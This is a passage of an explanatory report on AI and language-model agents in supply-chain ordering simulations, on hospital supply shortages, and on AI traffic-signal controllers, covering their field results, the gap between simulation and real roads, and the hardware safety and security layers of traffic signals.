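The cap helped Qwen-3 4B more in the longer game, where it lowered the average cost by 22% and the highest cost by 45%, and cut the standard deviation from 26% of the average to 12%. However, the researchers set the cap knowing how much customers would buy over the whole game. A real company has to guess, and if it guesses too low, the cap will block orders it needs when customer demand rises.

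The largest improvement came from training Qwen-3 4B on simulated games with reinforcement learning. After each batch of games, the training made a decision more likely if it had led to lower costs than the same company's decisions in the same week of the other games. During training, all four companies shared one model, so it learned from every point in the chain. During the test, each company ran its own copy and had access only to its own stock and orders.

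Training reduced the average cost from 1,585 to 952 and the highest cost from 2,847 to 1,353. No company ordered 100 cases or more in any week. The model trained on randomly generated demand, not the test's demand pattern, so it probably learned something general about ordering.

When the researchers trained a separate model for each company on that company's results alone, average costs were higher than with no training, and extreme orders remained. The best shared model had also learned from each company's own costs, so its advantage probably came from pooling the four companies' experience. Such pooling could be hard to arrange outside a simulation, because independent companies may not want to share their costs. A cap doesn't require companies to share costs, and a business can apply it to a model that it cannot retrain.

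### Comparisons with ordering formulas

An agent that beats students in a game may not improve a real supply chain. The game has one product and fixed delays, and players can't phone a supplier to ask about a late delivery. Long and colleagues note that managers have performed about as well as students in earlier Beer Game experiments, so recruiting professionals might not change the comparison much. But many companies already use ordering formulas, and the study did not include one.

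Joo and colleagues made that comparison with much newer models. In their version of the game, a retailer, a wholesaler, an importer and an overseas factory trade over 40 days. All the agents know how likely each level of customer demand is. These are the average costs over ten demand patterns in normal conditions:

| Who places the orders | Average cost | Compared with the formula |
|---|---|---|
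| Standard ordering formula | 593 | |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | +4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | +16% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | +44% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | +77% |
| Rule that imitates human players | 1,284 | +116% |

All four models beat the imitation of human players, but none beat the formula. So an agent can outperform people at this game and still be a poor replacement for ordinary software. The models ran with little reasoning effort, and more effort might have narrowed the gap. The researchers had also tuned the formula's stock targets for this demand, which gave it an advantage.

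The agents might have made up for this by using information that a formula cannot process. Joo and colleagues tested that with typhoon warnings. On day 11, a written warning gave a 50% chance that the importer's port would close for three days from day 17. An update on day 15 raised the chance to 70% or lowered it to 30%. A closure would hold up about 12 units, so the expected loss under the first warning was six units. The best response the researchers found was for the importer alone to add about half of the expected loss to its stock, which saved only about 1% of the chain's costs.

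Three of the four models over-ordered when the update pointed towards a port closure. Their chains bought 1.8 to 3.3 times as many extra units as a formula-run chain whose importer stocked up by the full expected loss. The fourth model, GPT-6.1 Terra, stayed close to the formula-run chain's amount. The retailers and wholesalers stocked up too, although their goods did not come directly through the port. When retailers and wholesalers in a formula-run chain did the same, they drained the importer's stock before the port closed, which left the chain worse off than if everyone had ignored the warning.

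On average, the warning raised costs in all four AI-run chains, by 17 for Terra and by 169 for Sonnet. The increases for Terra and Sol were small enough to be due to chance, but costs for Opus and Sonnet rose under all ten demand patterns.

Other studies also find that language-model agents produce the bullwhip effect, but they differ on how stable the agents are. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) found that order variance was much lower among the agents than among human players. Amar (2026), in *MANGO Arena*, tested three small models in a similar four-company chain and found large differences between reruns. In a scenario with a fire at the supplier's plant, GPT-6 Luna faced identical customer demand in each run, yet the variance of the supplier's orders was 8 times that of demand in one run and 134 times in another. Amar ran only three demand patterns of 12 rounds each, so the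 individual figures are rough.

Much of the swing in Amar's test came from agents that ordered in bursts. Customers bought about 12 units per round, but a typical retailer run by Luna ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0. There was no delivery fee to justify this. A script that ordered exactly what its customer had ordered avoided almost all the swings, except at the supplier during the fire.

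### How over-ordering can cause shortages

When goods are scarce, one buyer's large order can leave others without enough. Suppose ten hospitals each need 10 boxes of a drug and the supplier has 100. If one hospital's software orders 30 and the supplier divides the stock in proportion to the orders, that hospital receives 25 boxes and the others receive about eight each. The others then have a reason to inflate their own orders next time.

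*ShortageSim* (2025) simulates a drug supply chain in which language-model agents react to official shortage announcements. Joo and colleagues report that stockpiling in the simulation more than doubled when alerts were issued before a shortage was confirmed, while total supply stayed largely the same. Real hospitals may react differently, but the result suggests that early warnings can encourage hoarding if nothing limits the orders that follow.

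England's health service imposed such a limit in March 2026, after a cyberattack halted production and disrupted shipping at the medical equipment company Stryker. NHS England's *Stryker Medical* (2026), a letter to hospitals, estimated that the stock already in the UK would last about two weeks at normal ordering volumes. If every hospital had doubled its orders, the stock would have lasted about one week. NHS England told hospitals to keep to their usual amounts and warned that disproportionate orders would not be filled. An interim ordering system gave priority to the most important clinical uses. Stryker cancelled hospital orders placed between 11 and 16 March because it couldn't process them. The letter warned of further disruption but did not report harm to patients.

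### Hospital shortages and failed ordering systems

The Stryker attack and the following cases mostly involve systems that stopped working or suppliers that could not deliver. None of them involved a language-model agent or a shortage caused by software ordering too much.

The clearest harm to patients occurred in Sweden in October 2019, after five regions switched to a new supplier, Apotekstjänst. The Local's *Swedish hospital hits eighth day of cancelled surgeries* (2019) reported that the company had failed to deliver basics such as sterile gloves, catheters and hand disinfectant. Uppsala University Hospital stopped routine surgery because the deliveries it received could not cover both regular care and emergencies. In a later report, The Local counted 150 cancelled operations in Uppsala, and 42 in the Dalarna region on a single day.

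Software may have contributed to the Swedish shortage, but it was probably not the main cause. A review published by Region Uppsala found that Apotekstjänst had overestimated its ability to take on the contract. It added that poor IT support had "possibly" made this worse, because the warehouse and ordering systems were incompatible.

In England, NHS Supply Chain, which buys and delivers hospital supplies, relies on a 30-year-old system called RESUS. PYMNTS's *Healthcare Procurement Has a Growing Hacking Problem* reports that the system handles more than $5 billion of health service spending a year and that hackers have attacked it continually.

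NHS Supply Chain (2025) stated in response to an information request that it records alerts about the system's operation in ServiceNow, which IT departments use to manage faults and other problems. Some of those alerts may therefore reflect ordinary breakdowns rather than hacking. In a fact sheet, NHS Supply Chain (2026) describes the old system as a "critical single‑point‑of‑failure risk" and sets out plans to retire it.

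A cyberattack on the IT company Tietoevry disrupted the supply of medicines at Uppsala University Hospital. UNN's *In Sweden, after a cyberattack, a university hospital is forced to order* reports that the electronic drug-ordering system was still down almost three weeks later. Staff in the intensive care unit for heart and chest patients had to order with pen, paper and fax. The report describes extreme difficulty in ordering but does not confirm that any drug ran out.

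The public health service in Queensland, Australia, launched new purchasing software in August 2019. iTnews' *Qld Health's new SAP ERP wobbles in week one* relays a newspaper report that the system crashed soon after its launch and that hospital staff bought supplies on credit cards and hoarded stock. Queensland Audit Office's *Queensland Health's new finance and supply chain management system* (2020) confirms that there were significant problems, although the health service indicated little or no adverse effect on patient care. Hospital staff who doubt that the next order will arrive have good reason to buy more than they need, and this hoarding is a familiar cause of the bullwhip effect.

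An ordering agent could fail in the same ways as these older systems, because it too depends on servers, networks and suppliers' software. It can also fail without anyone noticing. In Amar's first round of tests, 22 of 288 requests to one model returned no usable answer, and the software treated each one as an order for zero units. In a hospital, a failed request for gloves could look the same as a decision that there were enough gloves. Amar changed the software to record failed requests separately, and a hospital could also alert a buyer whenever a request fails.

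## How AI chooses which traffic gets a green light

A green light for one road means a red light for another, so a controller divides the time at an intersection among phases, the sets of traffic movements that can safely have a green light together. A simple crossroads might have four: north–south traffic going straight, north–south traffic turning left, and the same two for east–west traffic. Each change of phase takes a few seconds of yellow and red, so switching too often leaves less time for green lights.

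### Fixed and vehicle-actuated timing

Under fixed timing, a signal repeats the same schedule regardless of traffic. In a 90-second cycle, north–south traffic might get 45 seconds of green and east–west traffic 35, with 10 seconds for the changes between them. Engineers work out the schedule from past traffic counts and usually prepare several for different times of day. They can also coordinate neighbouring signals. A car travelling at 50 km/h takes 29 seconds to reach an intersection 400 metres away, so the green there should start 29 seconds later. Fixed timing is still common because it is simple, cheap and stable, according to *EvolveSignal* (2025), and it works without live sensors.

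Vehicle-actuated timing relies on detectors in or above the road. A phase gets a minimum green, perhaps 10 seconds, and each approaching car extends it by a few seconds, up to a maximum. If no more cars come, the signal moves to the next phase. Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* that this flexibility matters little in light traffic, where the minimum greens largely determine the timing, or when demand far exceeds capacity and most phases run to their maximum, much as in a fixed plan. The same limits apply to an AI controller, so it can help most on roads that are busy but not far over capacity.

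### The max-pressure rule

An ordinary actuated signal extends a green for approaching cars without checking whether the road beyond has room for them. The max-pressure rule calculates a pressure for each phase by subtracting the number of cars already on the road ahead from the number waiting, then multiplying the result by the flow capacity, the rate at which cars can pass through on green. The phase with the highest pressure gets the next green.

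Suppose both directions have the same flow capacity, so that only the subtraction matters. North–south has 12 cars waiting and 10 in the road ahead, while east–west has 8 waiting and 1 ahead:

North–south pressure = 12 − 10 = 2

East–west pressure = 8 − 1 = 7

East–west traffic gets the green light despite its shorter queue because the road ahead of it is nearly clear. Releasing the north–south cars would mostly move them from one queue to the next.

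Each intersection needs only the counts from its own roads, yet under its assumptions the rule is mathematically guaranteed to keep queues from growing without limit if any timing scheme could. *EvoSignal* (2026) lists later versions that relax those assumptions or make the rule more practical. One accounts for the limited space on the road ahead, and another serves the phases in a regular cycle. A regular cycle helps a driver alone on a side street, because one car with an empty road ahead has a pressure of 1 and under the basic rule could wait as long as the main road's pressure stays above 1.

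### Planning ahead and learning by trial

Surtrac, a system from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, plans further ahead. Smith, Barlow and colleagues (2013) describe in *SURTRAC* how a computer at each intersection sorts approaching cars into queues and platoons (groups travelling close together). It treats each queue or platoon as a job waiting for a single machine and searches for the order that gives the least total delay. In the first street test, the plan covered the next two minutes, and the computer can revise it as often as once a second. It also sends neighbouring intersections a forecast of the cars heading their way. Surtrac calculates its plans from a model that engineers wrote and does not learn by trial and error.

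A reinforcement-learning controller does. The one that Kwesiga and colleagues built observes the number of cars in each lane and how long the current phases have been green. Its action is to choose which of eight compatible pairs of phases to serve next. Its reward is a penalty for delay:

Reward = −(total delay of all cars, in seconds ÷ 300)

Three cars delayed by 30, 60 and 60 seconds give the same reward, −0.5, as one car delayed by 150 seconds, because the formula does not account for how the delay is shared among cars.

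Training ran for 5,000 simulated hours, or about seven months of continuous traffic. It was done in simulation because no city would let an untrained system control real traffic for that long.

### Traffic-R1, a language-model controller

In *Traffic-R1*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave the same kind of choice to a language model. The model, also called Traffic-R1, has 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so it is small enough to run on modest hardware. It receives a written list of the cars queuing and approaching in each phase, writes out some reasoning and picks one phase. It can also use a written incident report. In one example, 20 cars were queuing on the northern approach, but the model gave east–west traffic the green because an ambulance was coming from the east.

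In the first stage of training, Traffic-R1 practised on 3,000 cases. For each case, a model had proposed a signal phase, a simulator had tested it, and two traffic experts had accepted or corrected the choice. Traffic-R1 earned a reward when its choice matched the experts' and when its answer followed the required format. In the second stage, it controlled a simulated grid of 16 intersections, and its reward depended on queues and waiting times.

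Traffic-R1's training cases contained the experts' choices but not their reasons. In *ProcessLight*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn that a model trained only on outcomes can learn faulty reasoning, because that reasoning earns the full reward whenever it leads to the right choice. An operator therefore can't treat Traffic-R1's explanation as proof that the decision was sound.

Intersections controlled by Traffic-R1 also exchange messages. They are split into two groups, like the black and white squares of a chessboard. The model chooses phases for the first group and sends messages to the neighbouring intersections, then uses those messages when choosing phases for the second group. In tests, removing the messages made the model worse at tasks that need several intersections to cooperate, such as clearing a route for an ambulance, but had much less effect on its control of ordinary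 traffic.

Zou and colleagues also tested the model on written descriptions of incidents at single intersections, drawn from traffic managers' records. It chose the managers' action 85% of the time, which is good for its size, though two much larger models scored 88% and 93%. A controller that chooses a different action from the managers in about one incident out of seven still needs supervision.

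### Results on real streets

Traffic-R1 works at 10 intersections in a Chinese city that the researchers do not name, serving more than 55,000 drivers a day. The paper's summary reports that it shortened average queues by more than 5% and halved operators' workload. The detailed results are better than that. Over six weeks, the city alternated each week between Traffic-R1 and manual control by its operators, and the researchers compared weekday evening peaks:

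| | Manual control | Traffic-R1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average queue | 34.5 | 31.3 | −9.3% |
| Maximum queue | 50.3 | 48.1 | −4.4% |
| Operators' hours per day | More than 2 | More than 0.5 | About −75% |

Alternating the weeks was sensible, because a gradual change in traffic would affect both methods. But each method ran for only about three weeks, and the results are reported without a margin of error. The comparison also leaves out actuated timing and max-pressure, either of which might have beaten manual control too. Three of the seven authors list the technology company PCITECH as an affiliation.

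The model had limited authority in the deployment. For routine traffic, a separate program forecasts the next day's flows from the past 30 days of traffic, Traffic-R1 drafts a timing plan, and experts at the traffic authority approve it before it takes effect. The model adjusts the lights live only during incidents, under expert supervision. The shorter queues are therefore mainly evidence that a language model can draft good plans for people to approve.

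Surtrac did control the lights second by second, and its reported benefits were larger. Smith and colleagues tested it at nine intersections in Pittsburgh's East Liberty district. They drove set routes at four times of day, before and after Surtrac took over, and found improvements of 20% to 40% in measures such as travel time, stops and emissions. *A decentralized signal system pilot showed overall improvements* (2013), a summary from the U.S. Department of Transportation, reports average gains of more than 25% in travel time, speed, stops and waiting across twelve routes. The comparison was fairly demanding because the old system used actuated signals with plans that engineers had optimised for the rush hours.

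A before-and-after test can't rule out that traffic changed for other reasons, but a second test with similar results makes that less likely. *Real-Time Traffic Control for Urban Environments* (Barlow, Smith and colleagues, 2014) reports nearly the same benefits at nine more intersections. But Surtrac's developers carried out both evaluations, and Smith founded a company that sells the system. By 2018, Surtrac ran at 50 intersections in Pittsburgh, according to USDOT's *Surtrac for the People* (2018).

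Google's Green Light is much more widely used but has less control over signals. It uses driving data from Google Maps to suggest timing plans that could work better, and city engineers decide whether to adopt them. Google's *Project Green Light's work to reduce urban emissions using AI* says engineers can make a change in as little as five minutes with their existing equipment. According to Google Research, the service is available in more than 100 cities and affects up to 47 million car rides a month. The City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* reports that the programme has retimed or coordinated more than 100 intersections there.

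Google Research's evidence for Green Light's benefits is weaker than the system's reach might suggest. Based on early numbers, it describes "a potential for up to" 30% fewer stops and 10% lower greenhouse gas emissions. These are best-case figures, and the typical intersection could gain far less. Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* also calls the data preliminary and traces the figures to Google's own environmental report. In Heise's *Traffic control*, Henry Liu of the University of Michigan suggests that Green Light could cut the time spent at junctions in a city such as Birmingham by 20% to 30%, but he adds that everything depends on what the results are compared with, because an intersection that nobody has retimed for ten years is easy to improve.

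None of these field results comes from a reinforcement-learning controller that set the lights by itself. Zou and colleagues describe such deployments as rare, so the evidence for trained controllers comes almost entirely from simulation.

### Results in simulation

Liu's point about the comparison also applies to simulations. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) reports that a trained controller cut delay by 46.3% compared with fixed timing, but by 34.4% compared with actuated timing. The two figures imply that actuated timing alone cut delay by about 18% compared with fixed timing. For a city that already has detectors, the relevant figure is 34.4%.

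Other comparisons with actuated timing found smaller gains. Kwesiga and colleagues simulated one imaginary intersection and cut average delay by 11% to 32%, depending on the traffic movement. In *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Signalized Traffic Corridor Control*, Shuvo, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) simulated a real road in Coral Gables, Florida, using a model adjusted to match real traffic data. Delay fell by 4.9% to 19.9%, depending on the time of day.

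Max-pressure, a one-line formula, performs nearly as well as Traffic-R1. In one of Zou and colleagues' simulations, based on traffic in the Chinese city of Jinan, the average trip took 453 seconds with fixed timing, 274 with max-pressure and 270 with Traffic-R1. Across five such tests, trips were between 1% and 7% shorter with Traffic-R1 than with max-pressure.

The paper's comparisons with reinforcement-learning controllers are less trustworthy. It reports two sets of results for these controllers, one with training on a different road network and one with training on the test network. For a controller called Efficient-CoLight, the average travel times in the two sets differ by exactly 400.00 seconds in four of the five tests and exactly 200.00 seconds in the fifth. Separate simulations would almost never produce such round differences, so these figures can't be used to conclude which method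 is better.

*EvoSignal* uses a language model to write a short control program before installation and revise it based on how each version performs in simulation. The finished program runs without a language model, so it responds quickly and engineers can read every rule. In five simulated scenarios, waiting times were 16.8% to 49.2% lower than under the best of 12 other methods in each scenario. If the result holds on real streets, cities could benefit from programs written by a language model without needing one to control the lights in real time.

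### The simulation gap

The simulation gap is the loss of performance when a controller trained in simulation is used on real roads. The controller learns from simulated traffic, but real drivers may brake later, leave longer gaps or turn in different proportions, and real detectors miss cars.

Turnau, Da and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Local Grounded Action Transformation*, measured a version of this gap using two simulators. They trained controllers in one and tested them in the other, which stood in for reality. To imitate bad weather, they made cars in the test simulator accelerate and brake more gently and start more slowly. On a road with three intersections, the average trip time rose from 121 seconds in training to 310 in the simulated rain and 473 in the simulated snow.

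Some of that increase occurs because everyone drives more slowly in snow. Running a fixed plan in the same weather would have shown how much came from the controller's poor decisions, but the main results do not include this comparison.

The researchers tried to fix this by correcting the training. One model learns from test data how traffic would really respond to a choice of signal phase. A second model finds the choice that would produce the same response in the training simulator, and the controller practises with that choice instead. Trips then took 263 seconds in the rain and 456 in the snow. This closed about a quarter of the gap in the rain but only 5% in the snow.

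Changes in demand can also defeat a controller, even if drivers behave exactly as they did in training. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Traffic Signal Control*, trained controllers on the morning peak along a simulated Taiwanese road with five intersections. They then tested them late in the evening, with less than half the traffic. Some controllers had trained with a constant share of cars turning at each intersection, while others had trained with shares that varied at random. The ranges cover three versions of each controller, which differ in how much of the road they observe:

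| Method | Average trip at peak (seconds) | Average trip off-peak (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed timing | 384 | 129 |
| Max-pressure | 266 | 127 |
| Trained with constant turning shares | 250–266 | 130–136 |
| Trained with varied turning shares | 231–256 | 119–129 |

At the peak, the controllers trained with constant shares matched or beat max-pressure, but off-peak they did worse than even the fixed plan. Huang and colleagues' explanation is that a controller facing the same pattern every day can do well by memorising a schedule, without responding much to the cars in front of it. Varying the pattern stops a memorised schedule from working well.

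Kwesiga and colleagues similarly found that a controller trained on one demand pattern caused longer delays than actuated timing on the eastbound approach when the pattern changed sharply. A second controller, trained on three patterns, did better than actuated timing for most movements under the same change, even though the researchers had optimised the actuated signal for the new pattern. But both controllers received perfect counts of the cars in each lane, and the researchers left faulty sensors to future work. A city that relies on cameras would need to know what the controller does when one of them fails.

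### What language models do in practice

In the signal-control research that Sabir and colleagues reviewed, an established method (fixed timing, actuated timing, optimisation, max-pressure or reinforcement learning) runs the lights, while language models mostly interpret events, suggest strategies and explain decisions. The review covers four systems for signal control and public transport operations, not including Traffic-R1. In all four, the comparisons were too weak to show how much the language model contributed.

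*LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (2026) divides the work this way. A forecasting program predicts the traffic, and a conventional controller proposes actions. A language model then assesses the proposals and explains its recommendation, which a filter checks before the signal changes. Traffic-R1's routine work in China is similar, except that people do the checking.

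The model's slowness is one reason to keep it in an advisory role. Traffic-R1 takes just under two seconds on average to make a decision, which is acceptable for choosing the next phase but slow for reacting to a car that has just appeared. Max-pressure, by contrast, needs only a few subtractions. Whichever method chooses the phase, separate equipment still has to enforce safe clearance times and detect conflicting greens.

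### Road users missing from the reward

A reward based on total vehicle delay favours busy roads. Suppose keeping the main road green for another 30 seconds spares ten drivers a 30-second wait but makes two drivers on a side street wait 30 seconds longer. The extension prevents 300 seconds of delay and adds 60, so the controller extends the green. If the main road stays busy, the same calculation favours another extension 30 seconds later.

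This happened in a mild form in Kwesiga and colleagues' simulation. Under one unfamiliar demand pattern, the better-trained controller reduced delay on most of the busy movements but slightly increased it on two left turns, each with only 60 cars an hour, compared with actuated timing. The researchers attribute this to the reward, which minimises delay for the intersection as a whole.

The formula puts buses at a disadvantage because it counts vehicles rather than people. If an early green saves 20 seconds for a bus carrying 40 people but delays five solo drivers by 20 seconds each, total vehicle delay rises by 80 seconds, while total delay for people falls by 700 seconds. *EvoSignal* notes that some researchers already train controllers on people's waiting time across different kinds of transport. That approach would give the bus the early green in this example.

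The calculation may leave out pedestrians and cyclists. Kwesiga and colleagues' controller observes only vehicles in traffic lanes, so a crowd at a crossing does not affect its choices. Huang and colleagues count only four-wheeled vehicles, which excludes bicycles and the scooters common on many Taiwanese streets. The original Surtrac minimised delay for vehicles, and the 2018 USDOT account describes pedestrian-friendly extensions as an upgrade.

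The headline field results for Traffic-R1, Surtrac and Green Light also leave out pedestrian waiting times. They cover queues, vehicle trips, stops and emissions, so a city could report a success even if people on foot waited longer to cross.

Adding pedestrians to the reward is hard. A push button shows that somebody is waiting but not how many people are, so a fair count needs cameras or other sensors. The city also has to decide how heavily to weight pedestrians' waiting time against drivers', because more training can't determine that.

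A simpler protection is to set some requirements outside the controller. At Traffic-R1's intersections, regulations require a pedestrian phase during the morning and evening peaks, regardless of the model's output. A city could also set a maximum wait, such as 90 seconds, for every approach and crossing. The average car trip would be a little slower, but everyone would get a turn within that limit, however few people were waiting with them.

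## What stops a bad signal decision from causing a crash

An AI controller can pick the wrong phase and keep people waiting, but it normally can't give green lights to two streams of traffic that would collide. Its choice passes through several layers of ordinary software and hardware before it reaches the lamps. These layers follow fixed rules and work the same way whether a timer, a trained controller or a language model made the choice.

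### Permitted phases and minimum times

Engineers decide in advance which traffic movements can run together, and the controller picks from that list. If no phase on the list combines north–south and east–west traffic, the controller cannot request one, however badly it misestimates queue lengths.

Some permitted signal phases still let vehicles and pedestrians cross paths. In the US, a green arrow generally means that no other vehicle with a green or yellow light will cross the driver's path, according to Roundabout Tech's *Steady (Stop-and-Go) Operation of Traffic Control Signals*, an unofficial copy of a chapter of the national manual. A plain green circle offers less protection, since drivers can turn left through gaps in oncoming traffic and must give way to people on the crossing. A controller that often chose the plain green over the arrow could cause more turning crashes without breaking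 any rule.

The controller must also keep each phase running for a minimum time, which for pedestrians depends on the width of the road. Wisconsin DOT's *Highway Traffic Signals*, the state's edition of the current national manual, recommends a walk signal of at least 7 seconds, followed by enough time for someone walking at 3.5 feet per second to finish crossing. On a road 60 feet wide, crossing takes about 17 seconds, for a total of about 24 seconds. Once the walk signal appears, the cross street normally can't get a green until that time is up, even if the controller detects a long queue there.

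### Yellow and all-red times

A yellow light has to last long enough for every approaching driver either to stop or to reach the intersection. On level ground, the standard formula is:

Yellow = t + v/(2a)

Here t is the driver's reaction time in seconds, v is the car's speed in feet per second, and a is the rate at which the driver brakes, in feet per second per second. At 44 feet per second (30 mph), with a reaction time of 1 second and a braking rate of 10:

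Yellow = 1 + 44/(2 × 10) = 3.2 seconds

The formula comes from the stopping distance. The car travels 44 feet while the driver reacts and about 97 feet while braking, for a total of about 141 feet. A driver closer to the intersection than that can't stop comfortably and has to keep going. At 44 feet per second, covering 141 feet takes 3.2 seconds, so even the furthest of these drivers reaches the intersection before the light turns red.

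That car still has to get across. For a short time, every direction therefore has a red light:

All-red = (w + L)/v

The width of the intersection is w, and the length of the car is L, both in feet. For a 60-foot intersection and a 20-foot car, the result is (60 + 20)/44 = 1.8 seconds.

Current guidance adjusts the results of these formulas. The Colorado Department of Transportation's *Guidelines for Traffic Signal Vehicle Change and Clearance Intervals* (2024) subtracts a second from the all-red, because drivers with a new green take a moment to enter the intersection, but sets a minimum of 1 second. In the example, this would shorten the all-red from 1.8 seconds to the 1.0-second minimum. In 2014 slides, the Florida Department of Transportation acknowledged the same recommended subtraction but kept a minimum of 2 seconds.

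Colorado sets the yellow more cautiously, using the speed that 85% of drivers stay at or below or, where nobody has measured speeds, the speed limit plus 7 mph. On a level road with a 30 mph limit, this gives a yellow of 3.8 seconds. The yellow and all-red together last 4.8 seconds, close to the 5.0 seconds from the basic formulas.

FHWA reports that well-timed yellow lights reduce red-light running by 36% to 50%, all crashes by 8% to 14% and injury crashes by 12%.

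An AI controller might reduce delay by trimming these times, but US rules don't allow it. Under Wisconsin's edition of the manual, the yellow can't vary from one cycle to the next within a timing plan, and the all-red can't shrink. The signal may extend the all-red if a detector indicates that a car is about to run the light. A false prediction delays other drivers slightly but doesn't reduce anyone's protection.

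The formulas protect a car that keeps moving at the expected speed. A cyclist travelling at 15 feet per second on a 6-foot bicycle needs (60 + 6)/15 = 4.4 seconds to clear the same intersection. If the cyclist enters just before the red, the 1.8-second all-red ends while the bicycle still has more than half the distance to cover.

### The signal monitor

The last layer is the signal monitor, also called a conflict monitor or malfunction management unit. It is a separate device in the roadside cabinet that reads the electrical outputs to the lamps. Technicians configure it with the combinations of signals that are allowed. If it detects a forbidden combination, such as green for both north–south and east–west traffic, it switches the whole intersection to flashing lights.

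The monitor checks the outputs, whatever the reason for the controller's choice, so it can catch a wiring fault as well as a software error. The manual for one model from Rae lists checks for conflicting signals, a missing red, two colours showing at once, and yellow or clearance times that are too short.

Wisconsin's manual requires a monitor that can start the flashing mode, along with an independent mechanism to flash the lamps. Switching off the controller or the monitor must not stop the flashing. A crashed controller or an AI agent that has lost its connection therefore can't restore the green lights by accident.

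A monitor can also break. Toronto Transportation's *Maintenance Recommendation for Conflict Monitor Check Procedure* (2012) describes how to test one on the street. While a police officer directs traffic, technicians power each conflicting lamp and check that the monitor reacts. To simulate a missing red, they remove the switches that power the lamps. They also step rapidly through the yellow and red to check that the monitor detects short clearance times. Toronto warns that a monitor with incorrect voltage thresholds or erratic behaviour in extreme temperatures could still pass these tests.

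The monitor can't detect what drivers see. The Jefferson County, Colorado, public information page *Is it possible for two conflicting directions of traffic* notes that strong winds or accidents occasionally turn a signal head towards the wrong traffic. The electrical outputs would still be correct, so the monitor would have no fault to detect.

### When signals flash or go dark

Flashing lights are safer than conflicting greens, but they leave road users to work out who goes first. A flashing red means the same as a stop sign, and a flashing yellow lets drivers proceed with caution. TxDOT's *Flashing Operation* calls for flashing red in every direction after a malfunction. It warns that mixing red and yellow can confuse drivers used to all-red flashing. A driver at a flashing red might pull out, expecting the cross traffic to stop too.

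A planned switch to flashing must not end a driver's green without warning, but Wisconsin's manual allows the monitor to make the signals flash at any moment. A car could be entering on green when the light begins to flash red. The pedestrian signals also go dark, so people halfway across lose their countdown. FDOT's *Traffic Engineering Manual* (2009) likewise requires dark pedestrian signals in flashing mode.

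The best-known crash evidence comes from cities that flash their signals overnight to reduce waiting. In Winston-Salem, North Carolina, overnight right-angle crashes fell sharply after engineers returned 19 intersections to normal operation. This suggests that flashing is riskier than normal operation, but the evidence is an imperfect guide to malfunctions because overnight flashing usually gives the main road yellow and happens in light traffic. Engineers may also have chosen intersections with unusually bad records, where crashes would probably have fallen anyway.

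The lamps can't flash in a power cut unless the cabinet has a backup supply. Wisconsin's manual recommends one for most signals that coordinate with railway crossings, where a dark signal could leave cars queuing on the tracks.

An AI system that often triggered the monitor would therefore create a danger of its own. It is better to reject a bad request before it reaches the lamps and let the ordinary controller continue. The monitor should act only if a bad request gets through.

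### Harms that pass through every layer

All these layers check whether the lights form a legal pattern, but they can't check whether it makes sense for the people at the intersection.

A side street can wait ten minutes even when every green, yellow and red on the main road has the correct length. If a push button breaks, the controller receives no request from a waiting pedestrian, and the signal can keep showing a legal "don't walk". People who wait too long may decide the light is broken and cross against it. In both cases, a poor decision about waiting time could lead to a crash that the clearance times were meant to prevent.

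Slow walkers may still be in the road when the other traffic gets a green light. Someone who walks at 2.3 feet per second and starts when the walk signal appears covers about 39 feet in the 17 seconds from the earlier example, which leaves 21 feet of a 60-foot road to cross. A controller that detects only cars can't detect that someone is still crossing. A city can provide more time when someone holds down the button, or use sensors that track people on the crossing.

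A green light can also send cars into a road that doesn't have room for them. Suppose 300 feet of road separates two intersections and each queued car takes up 25 feet, so each lane holds 12 cars. If the first signal releases 20 cars into a lane while the second stays red, eight won't fit, and some may stop in the first intersection. The all-red formula doesn't help because it assumes that cars keep moving.

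Most signal decisions depend on sensors. A camera facing low sun might report an empty road when 15 cars are waiting, and the controller would then set signal timings that are reasonable for an empty road. The monitor checks the lamps, so it cannot detect this error.

Ambulances can use preemption, a conventional function that interrupts normal signal timing to give emergency vehicles a green. If it fails, the ambulance may wait at a red light that the rules allow. False activations are also risky because Wisconsin's manual allows the signal to shorten or skip the pedestrian times during the switch to preemption, though not to shorten the yellow. An AI system that mistook a delivery van for an ambulance could therefore cut short a pedestrian's crossing without breaking any rules.

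Even the number of phase changes may affect safety, because each one forces approaching drivers to decide whether to stop. With the example's 5 seconds of yellow and all-red, a controller changes phase 180 times an hour if its greens always last 15 seconds, and 72 times if they always last 45. Both schedules could satisfy the same minimum times.

*Safety testing and enhancement of urban traffic signals for safe deployment* proposes looking for such problems before installation. A second AI system searches a simulation for traffic patterns that make the controller dangerous. The researchers weight estimated crash severity by how likely each pattern is to occur, using more than 11 years of traffic counts from real signals. They then retrain weak controllers on the dangerous patterns. This consistently lowered the estimated risk, with a slight to modest loss of efficiency. But the severity estimates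 are substitutes for real crashes, so the method still needs to be tested against what happens on real streets.

One mistake can also affect many intersections at once. If a central system sends the same poor timing plan to 100 signals, each monitor will check its own cabinet and find no fault, but congestion may still spread across the city.

### Security

Outsiders could cause this kind of disruption deliberately. In 2014 a University of Michigan team, working with a road agency's permission, showed that it could take control of a network of nearly 100 connected signals and change their timing. If the team had tried to set conflicting greens, the monitors would have forced the lights to flash. This hardware greatly reduced the risk of a direct collision, but an attacker could still cause congestion.

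Researchers later found in simulation that false data from a single connected car could cause an adaptive controller to create long queues. Even a better AI controller still makes bad choices if someone feeds it false data.

Newer equipment supports encryption and stronger logins, and the US electrical manufacturers' association published a security standard for traffic equipment in 2018. But cities replace roadside cabinets slowly, so old equipment can stay in use for many years. Encryption also can't correct a false reading from an authorised sensor. Each intersection therefore needs a stored timing plan that it can run without a central computer, and limits that the computer can't remove.

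### Putting a language model above the controller

Some researchers let a language model adjust the settings of a conventional controller, which continues to choose the phases.

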